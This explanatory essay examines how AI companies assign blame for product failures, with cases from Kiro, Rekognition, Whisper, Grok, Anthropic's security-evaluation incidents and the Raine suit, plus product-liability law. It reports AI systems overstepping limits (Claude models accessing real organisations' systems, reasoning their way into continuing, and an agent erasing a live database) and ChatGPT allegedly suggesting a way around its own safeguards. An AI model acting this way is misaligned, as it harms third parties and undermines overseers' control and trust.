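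Amazon was also more candid in its March statement than in its February one. It conceded that its own systems had let a "user error" by an engineering team spread further than it should have. Amazon still attributed the error to a user, but it also accepted that a well-built system limits the damage one person's mistake can do.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

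Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank and were misled. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

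Elish's second example, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is closer to software. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misread the situation and crashed into the Atlantic. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This one did, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Elish adds that "human error" generally means an error by the operator, and seldom one by the designers.

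The 2018 Uber crash followed the same pattern at first. Days after the car killed a pedestrian, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the safety driver. The findings about the disabled braking came two months later.

Elish does not claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the story, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society as a person can.

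Amazon's account of the Kiro outage fits the first half of the idea well. Its argument about the default setting works the same way as the autopilot rule. If the agent asks for authorization unless somebody tells it otherwise, every action that looks unauthorized counts as the fault of whoever configured the agent, and never as a failure of the tool.

The second half, that the blamed person had little control, fits less well. The engineers faced no emergency of the kind that overwhelmed the pilots, and they could apparently have kept approvals on or given the agent a narrower task. Middleton's criticism applies to them as much as to Amazon. But nothing suggests that they decided to give AI tools an operator's permissions or set the target for weekly use, and "misconfigured access controls" refers to something that Amazon maintains as an organisation. Nobody has publicly named the engineer,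 and there is no report of any punishment. The Kiro case is a mild example at most, because the blame fell on an unidentified "user".

People sometimes take the blame without any company asking them to. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

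Grigorev did have control, since Claude Code's settings let a user require permission before certain actions. His lesson is useful to other engineers, but it explains only part of the failure, because an agent about to erase a database could also stop and ask whether it is the real one. Elish worries that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. They may not report a product failure either, and then no incident database will record it unless they write about it publicly, as Grigorev did.

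### The default setting at fault: Rekognition, 2018

Amazon had blamed errors on a wrong setting years before Kiro. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by comparing photos of the members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The ACLU had left it at 80%, and Amazon recommended 99% for law enforcement. Amazon's technical point was sound, since a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Amazon reported that its own larger test at 99% produced no false matches.

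But Amazon had chosen 80% as the default confidence threshold, so a customer who changed nothing got a setting that Amazon called unsuitable for police work. Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police customer, and reported in January 2019 that the office did not use a confidence threshold at all. The ACLU's test was therefore closer to how this office used the product than Amazon's recommended setting was. This does not prove that the office misidentified anybody, and its officers may well have checked each match by eye.

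In June 2020, Amazon put a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face recognition, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. A moratorium is blunt, but unlike a recommendation, it does not depend on each police force finding the right setting.

### A use the developer advised against: Whisper, 2024

OpenAI openly released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022 and advised against using it in high-risk settings. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using tools built on Whisper to write up consultations, and that the model sometimes added whole sentences nobody had spoken. About 30,000 clinicians used one of these tools, made by Nabla.

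OpenAI's position was stronger than Amazon's had been. Its advice was public, and it could not monitor a model that anyone could download and run. Nabla chose to use the model in medical consultations and was better placed than OpenAI to test it there. A doctor who signs a note without reading it also bears some responsibility.

However, the advice does not explain why Whisper invented sentences. Researchers had found the same fault in ordinary recordings, in roughly 1% of the segments they tested, so it was not caused by medical use. An invented sentence can do more harm in a hospital, but the underlying fault is the same. A record that classified the hospital cases only as out-of-scope use would leave out information that every other user of Whisper needs.

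Once tens of thousands of clinicians use a tool, nobody can call that use atypical. In March 2025, OpenAI released newer transcription models, which it presented as more accurate than Whisper. Whisper remains available, and OpenAI still relies on the people who download it to follow the advice on high-risk use.

### Breach of terms: Grok, January 2026

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or bikinis, and posted the results in public replies.

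Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X's safety account repeated the message. This is reasonable as a statement about the users.

The comparison with uploading leaves out the product's role, though, because these pictures did not exist until Grok made them. Grok could have prevented each one by refusing, so every picture was also a safeguard failure. The requests were also foreseeable, since xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator in August 2025.

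Regulators looked at the company as well as the users. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. Meanwhile, X had limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users.

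X announced that block less than two weeks after Musk warned users. A reliable block is harder to build than to announce, but the company evidently had options in December other than threatening its customers.

### What would test each explanation

The four forms call for different evidence, most of which the company holds.

| Explanation | Where it came up | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
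| Breach of terms | Grok; OpenAI's defence in the Raine case | Whether the product refused such requests, and how easily it could have |
| Wrong setting | Rekognition; Kiro | What the default was, and how many customers changed it |
| Operator error | Kiro; Amazon's retail outage | How often other people and tools make the same error with the same access |
| Untypical use | Whisper | What share of real use looks like the use that failed |

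Companies often combine these forms of explanation. In its reply about Kiro, Amazon cited both a wrong setting and an operator's error, and each explanation made the other sound more complete.

### A misconfiguration and a misaligned model

Anthropic had a similar explanation available in the summer of 2026, and at first it mostly relied on it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

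Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). But it also wrote that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had fallen short of ideal behaviour regardless of what the model believed, and that the company was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and a closer study of the first three had changed its view of the models. It now described two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic added that it should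 not have used what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The reassessment rested partly on a kind of test that Amazon's argument about Kiro lacks. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents, leaving the network misconfigured but changing the evidence the model saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Because the network was misconfigured in all of these re-runs, the misconfiguration does not explain the differences.

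Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the misconfigured test environments had been sealed off as intended, but it also holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail. Both statements can be true of the same incident, so a classification that allows only one cause would have to omit either the misconfiguration or Claude's behavior.

This example has limits as evidence. Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation. It had no customer to blame, and it presents the findings as one reason for pacing AI development, a policy it already supports. It also used a version of the untypical-use explanation by saying that it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the attacks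 themselves but less clear for recklessness in general, and Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours before.

Anthropic's changes addressed both parts of its diagnosis. It tightened the test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and added tests for the behaviour itself, including a misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve within its permitted scope. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real behaviour. But if it had left the incidents classified as a network fault, it would have had little reason to measure these rates.

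## Does breaking the terms of use excuse the developer in court?

In the United States, a user's breach of the terms does not usually excuse the maker of a product that injured somebody. Judges and juries can find that an injury had several causes, and they ask whether the maker could have expected the user's conduct, even if the terms prohibited it. How this doctrine applies to chatbots is still uncertain. OpenAI has pleaded misuse in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and as of early December 2026 no court is known to have ruled on that defence.

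### The American rule on misuse

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, even if the seller took every possible care. The commentary makes an exception for abnormal handling, such as when a person knocks a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off or a child eats too much candy.

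Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Sellers must plan for uses they can reasonably be expected to foresee, but not for every conceivable abuse.

The same Restatement limits how far warnings and disclaimers protect a seller. A warning does not replace a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted. Under section 18, disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, a clause saying that people use it at their "sole risk" should not defeat a claim over a poisoned child, though it may still help the developer in a dispute over a subscription fee.

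California's courts reached a similar position earlier. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an inexperienced substitute operator was hurt while using a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The state's Supreme Court held that this was an error, partly because the jury should have considered reasonably foreseeable use. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads misuse must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

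Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages an injured person recovers. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver was thrown from his car in a crash. His family blamed the door latch, and the defendants pointed out that he had not used his seat belt or locked the door. The California Supreme Court held that juries should compare the user's fault with the maker's responsibility for the defect and reduce the damages in proportion.

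Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take, trusts a wrong answer and suffers liver damage, with losses of $200,000. The jury finds the chatbot's design defective and the user careless for not reading the bottle, and it assigns 75% of the responsibility to the developer and 25% to the user. The user receives $150,000. If the shares were reversed, the user would receive $50,000 in California and nothing in the states that bar recovery by anyone who bears more than half of the fault.

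Breaking the terms of use does not shift a fixed percentage of the blame to the user. The jury weighs how careless the user was, and breaking a term the user never read is weak evidence of carelessness. Ignoring a clear warning next to the AI's answer would be much stronger evidence, so a developer that wants the user to share the blame has a good reason to put its warnings where people will see them.

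All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which American law has not settled. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the suit over the teenager's death is apparently the first to test whether the law on injuries from consumer goods also covers a generative AI chatbot. An earlier suit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, got past a motion to dismiss in May 2025. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The ruling did not decide whether any of the claims were true.

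### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their current complaint, the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), includes strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims for unfair business practices and wrongful death. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

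Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. They allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him from January 2025, and that it later identified a medical emergency in photographs of his injuries but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep that evidence hidden. It also allegedly offered to draft his suicide note.

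The Raines call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They point to features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, such as its memory for personal details and its habit of affirming what users told it. According to the Raines, OpenAI's instructions originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They also say that OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The model was now supposed to give users who brought up self-harm a space to feel heard, and not to change the subject or end the conversation, while also not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

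The parents allege that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing does not prove that the February change caused the increase, since Adam might have written more anyway if his condition was getting worse. One can also reasonably argue for the newer instructions, because someone who finally mentions suicide and gets a flat refusal may feel rejected and stop asking for help. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could reasonably have designed something safer than either approach, such as a chatbot that listens but never discusses methods, and involves a human when the danger is obvious.

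### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. In the sentence that drew most of the attention, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The words "to the extent" make this an alternative argument, which defendants often plead but may never need. OpenAI's main position was that ChatGPT had not caused the death at all.

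Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI cited its rules requiring users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent and prohibiting the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also cited a rule that users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. It added that its FAQ page warned people not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it independently. A court would have to look at the texts in force while Adam was using ChatGPT, which rules out the usage policy of October 29, 2025, because OpenAI published it six months after he died.

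OpenAI also maintained that the full chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, so the public cannot check either side's selection of excerpts against them.

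The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This reply is strongest against the bypass clause, because The New York Times had reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT suggested a pretext under which it could answer such questions. If a jury accepts that Adam followed ChatGPT's own directions for getting around its safeguards, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it could not have expected the bypass.

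### Unauthorised and unforeseeable are different defences

OpenAI's five labels combine several legally distinct ideas. Breaking the developer's rules does not by itself defeat a product liability claim in California, but unforeseeable misuse can. OpenAI also pleaded lack of causation, comparative fault and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Each of these defenses requires different proof and would have a different effect.

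| Defence | What OpenAI would have to establish | Effect if it succeeds | How much the terms help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable misuse | The use was highly extraordinary and was the sole cause | The product claims fail | Little, since a ban suggests that OpenAI expected the use |
| Comparative fault | The user's own carelessness contributed | Damages fall in proportion | Somewhat, if the user saw and ignored a warning |
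| No causation | ChatGPT was not a substantial cause of the death | The claims that depend on the death fail | Not at all |
| Section 230 | The harmful content came from somebody else | The claims it covers are barred | Not at all |

(The Raines have to prove causation themselves, so on that point OpenAI only needs to leave the jury unpersuaded.)

Unforeseeability looks like the weakest of these defences. OpenAI had banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and repeatedly revised its instructions for how its models should respond to suicidal users, so it evidently considered such situations possible. Its evidence of more than 100 referrals also weakens the defence, because it shows that the product repeatedly detected the danger. OpenAI has since published figures on how many users show signs of distress.

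Even if the use were found to be foreseeable, the Raines would still have to prove that OpenAI's product was defective and that the defect contributed to the death. This requirement protects developers. If banning a dangerous use were enough to make a developer liable for it, developers would have a reason to write vaguer policies, and users would lose some useful warnings.

Causation is probably OpenAI's better argument. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. OpenAI could argue that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has even less of a duty. The Raines could reply that the counsellors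 in *Nally* had not discussed methods with the young man, and that their own case concerns a mass-market product, whose maker is responsible for its design.

To decide comparative fault, a jury would have to judge Adam's conduct by what can be expected of someone his age, and many jurors would be reluctant to call a suicidal 16-year-old careless. The defence fits much better when an adult has read a specific warning and ignored it.

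*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI also raised Section 230. The statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the statute does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI's best argument is that the model builds its answers from other people's writing and the user's prompts. But the sentences the Raines complain about appeared nowhere until ChatGPT produced them, and OpenAI's plea of misuse does not change who wrote them.

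### The litigation since then

The Raines' case is now one of many. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits from across California as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Coordination puts related cases before one judge, who manages their shared evidence and legal arguments. OpenAI supported it and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until that judge was assigned. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

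The petition for coordination described eight of the first cases, all involving GPT-4o. Five concerned the suicides of people aged 16 to 48, and three concerned users who survived but allegedly developed delusions. The lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case, but the misuse defence might succeed in one and fail in another because the chats, the warnings and the users' ages differ.

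The April 13, 2026 ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI* decided where an estate could sue, not whether the user had misused ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, where OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with an existing state suit over the deaths. He refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned the *Colorado River* doctrine, under which a federal court may step aside for a parallel state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one.

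In September 2026 OpenAI made a related argument in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

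This argument is about one man's plans, but the misuse doctrine is about kinds of use. OpenAI can foresee that a few users will plan violence, just as a carmaker can foresee that some drivers will crash without knowing which ones. However, courts are slower to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime, and they usually require more than general knowledge that crimes happen. Much would depend on what the gunman wrote and whether OpenAI's systems detected it or should have.

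Other suits involve no attempt to get round a safeguard. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The Daily Journal reports on another suit, in which the parents of a man who died after combining alcohol with two drugs allege that the chatbot recommended one of the drugs without warning that the combination could be fatal. In both cases the user asked for advice and allegedly followed it, much as the parent did with the paracetamol. The terms most relevant to such claims are OpenAI's warnings against relying on the output. But people ask health questions so often that these uses would be hard to call extraordinary.

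The states have mostly taken a different approach. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and some complain that its guardrails are easy to get around.

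The states are suing OpenAI largely under consumer protection law, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). A deception claim mainly concerns the company's own conduct, so a user's breach of the terms is mostly irrelevant. OpenAI can still cite its warnings as evidence that it told the truth about the risks, but a disclaimer in the terms generally does not excuse an advertisement that gives the opposite impression.

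As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling on OpenAI's misuse defence in any of these cases. This is not very surprising, because juries normally decide whether a use was foreseeable, and a court seldom reaches that question before the parties have exchanged evidence.

### People who never accepted the terms

The terms bind people who agree to them, and OpenAI treats anyone who uses its services as having accepted the current terms. Those terms also require private arbitration for many disputes. For an adult user, the arbitration clause may matter more than any rule about forbidden uses, because it can keep a claim from reaching a jury.

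Under California's Family Code, a minor may generally disaffirm, or cancel, a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the estate's representative may do so. The Raines could therefore argue that Adam's agreement to the terms does not bind them, but they would still have to address the evidence of how he used the product.

The parental consent rule is also weak because teenagers routinely use services without asking anybody. The attorneys general note that OpenAI's app carried age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and a developer that offers its app to 13-year-olds should expect them to use it, with or without permission. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, announced another suit in October over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their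 Fight* reports that his father, in Lebanon, believes conversations with ChatGPT led his son to think a person of good character was bound to suffer.

Third-party victims have the clearest position, because they never agreed to the terms. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. According to the state suit on behalf of her estate, she never used ChatGPT. Soelberg could not waive her rights by accepting the terms, but OpenAI can still argue that his crime was the real cause of her death or that he should bear most of the responsibility. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) limits that argument. A crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood that somebody would commit it is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

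The result in the invented liver case is different if someone other than the user is hurt. Suppose the user had passed the chatbot's advice to a visiting sister, who took the wrong dose and suffered the same $200,000 of losses. She is not at fault, and the jury again assigns 75% of the responsibility to the developer and 25% to the user. In California the developer would owe her all $120,000 of her economic losses but only 75% of the $80,000 for pain and suffering, or $60,000. She would collect $180,000 from the developer and would have to get the other $20,000 from the user. The developer owes her $20,000 less because the user was careless, and the user's breach of the terms doesn't reduce the amount any further.

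### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives developers even less room to rely on their terms of use. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so when a chatbot changes every few weeks, the parties may well argue about which version caused the harm.

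A product is defective under the new directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and instructions, its "reasonably foreseeable use", and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

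The directive also prevents a developer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, but someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. In the liver case, the sister could claim her full loss from the developer, to the extent that national law compensates pain and suffering. The developer could then try to recover a share from the user.

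The preamble leaves a significant gap by excluding information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, and the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer will probably argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The injured person can answer that the software that generated the dose is the product, and that producing false doses is a defect in it. That answer seems better, since a newspaper only prints what its columnist wrote, but the courts have not yet decided.

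### American bills

Congress has considered conflicting proposals. One, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, much as state law does, and would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. A deployer that intentionally misused a system contrary to its intended use could be liable as if it were the developer. Intended use therefore matters in the bill mainly as a way to hold such deployers liable. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and is not known to have advanced since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

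Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers legal immunity when professionals such as doctors use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and describe the system's known limitations and appropriate uses. The immunity would not cover recklessness. The bill is not known to have advanced. Granting immunity in return for disclosure is reasonable where a trained person can act on the documentation. But the bill would give an intended-use definition much more legal force than it has now, and a patient harmed by a bad recommendation would have neither written nor read the documentation.

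California has already passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault, so OpenAI can still plead misuse. To defeat a claim with that plea, it still has to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable.

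## How do car and medical-device regulators count misuse?

A court decides who should pay for one injury, but a safety regulator may look at hundreds of failures together and must decide whether to count those that involved misuse. American car regulators have had an answer since 1975, and the rules for medical-device makers lead to a similar result.

### The Wheels case

General Motors (GM) fitted an optional three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. Some of the wheels broke, and the government sued to make GM notify owners under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects. GM replied that owners had overloaded the trucks, often with heavy campers, and that the wheels were sound at the weights given in the owner's manual.

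In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) ruled on appeal that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes "reasonably foreseeable" abuse by owners, which he called ordinary abuse. Failures from age and wear do not count, and neither do failures from gross abuse, which a maker could not reasonably expect. He rejected GM's proposal to count only failures on trucks used within its specifications. He also rejected the government's proposal, which the trial judge had accepted, to count every failure, whatever the cause.

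Leventhal reasoned that Congress wanted to protect people as they actually drive, including owners who neglect their tires. GM could hardly claim that overloading was a surprise, since its own lawyer had told regulators that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But Leventhal would not have called a wheel defective for collapsing under four times its specified load. GM also did not have to plan for someone loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, even if a few owners probably would. Foreseeable use in this sense means the expected range of use, which is narrower than every use a maker can imagine.

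The rule also assigns the burden of proof. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 broken wheels, and most of the statements recorded little about the loads. Leventhal held that this was enough for the government's initial case. If a part is meant to last as long as the truck and more than a trivial number fail, the court presumes that the failures happened in specified use or ordinary abuse, and the maker must then prove gross abuse. Without that presumption, the regulator would have had to show years later, for each broken wheel, that nobody had overloaded the truck.

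GM accused owners of overloading the trucks. To judge what GM should have expected, Leventhal looked at what it had told its customers. A metal plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. The real limit was also hard to work out from the manual. An owner who found the right tire table and multiplied its figure by four could get 7,200 pounds for a truck whose limit was 6,000. GM's advertising suggested that the trucks could carry heavy loads. A 1965 brochure showed one carrying a camper and towing a motorboat, and some dealers sold the trucks with campers already installed.

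GM had also written to owners in 1969 to warn them about overloading. Leventhal held that these letters did not satisfy the duty to notify, because in them GM blamed certain uses of the truck and did not acknowledge any defect in the wheel. An AI developer does something similar when it responds to a run of failures by adding a warning to its terms.

Some owners had plainly carried far too much, so Leventhal sent the case back for a trial on gross abuse. GM then settled and recalled the wheels, so no court ever decided how much overloading counted as gross abuse.

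### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, has since extended the Wheels rule to software. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) agreed with commenters that unreasonable risks from predictable abuse of automated systems may be safety defects. It gave the example of a system that lets drivers give up control but does not adequately account for distracted drivers who have to take it back. The bulletin does not have the force of law. Tesla's later trouble fits its description fairly well.

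Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as a driver assistance system, which the driver must supervise at all times, so a driver who looks at a phone while Autopilot steers is misusing it. After a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer in May 2016, NHTSA investigated Autopilot and closed the case without identifying a defect trend. By then Tesla had added a system that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored its alerts.

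A second investigation, which began in 2021 and became EA22-002 the following year, ended differently. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports a review of 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The investigators put 467 of them into three categories:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
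- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road.

NHTSA set the other 489 crashes aside. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes 165 to another vehicle and lists 131 as indeterminate and 81 as unrelated or without Autopilot fully engaged. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious system, and 37 were listed as "other". NHTSA did not set crashes aside because of driver misuse, but it did so when data was missing, which left four fatal crashes in the indeterminate group out of the count.

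In 109 of the 211 frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it had been in view for at least five seconds. Tesla's lawyers could fairly say that those drivers were not watching the road. NHTSA concluded from the same figures that if so many drivers stop watching, the system is not doing enough to keep them watching.

NHTSA supported this with evidence from the design. The drivers had crashed while passing Tesla's checks that they were engaged. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering if the driver kept steering, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. The investigators thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. They also criticised the name "Autopilot", since competitors used more modest words such as "assist". The crashes on slippery roads counted towards the finding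 even though they happened outside the conditions Tesla recommended for the system.

The agency concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

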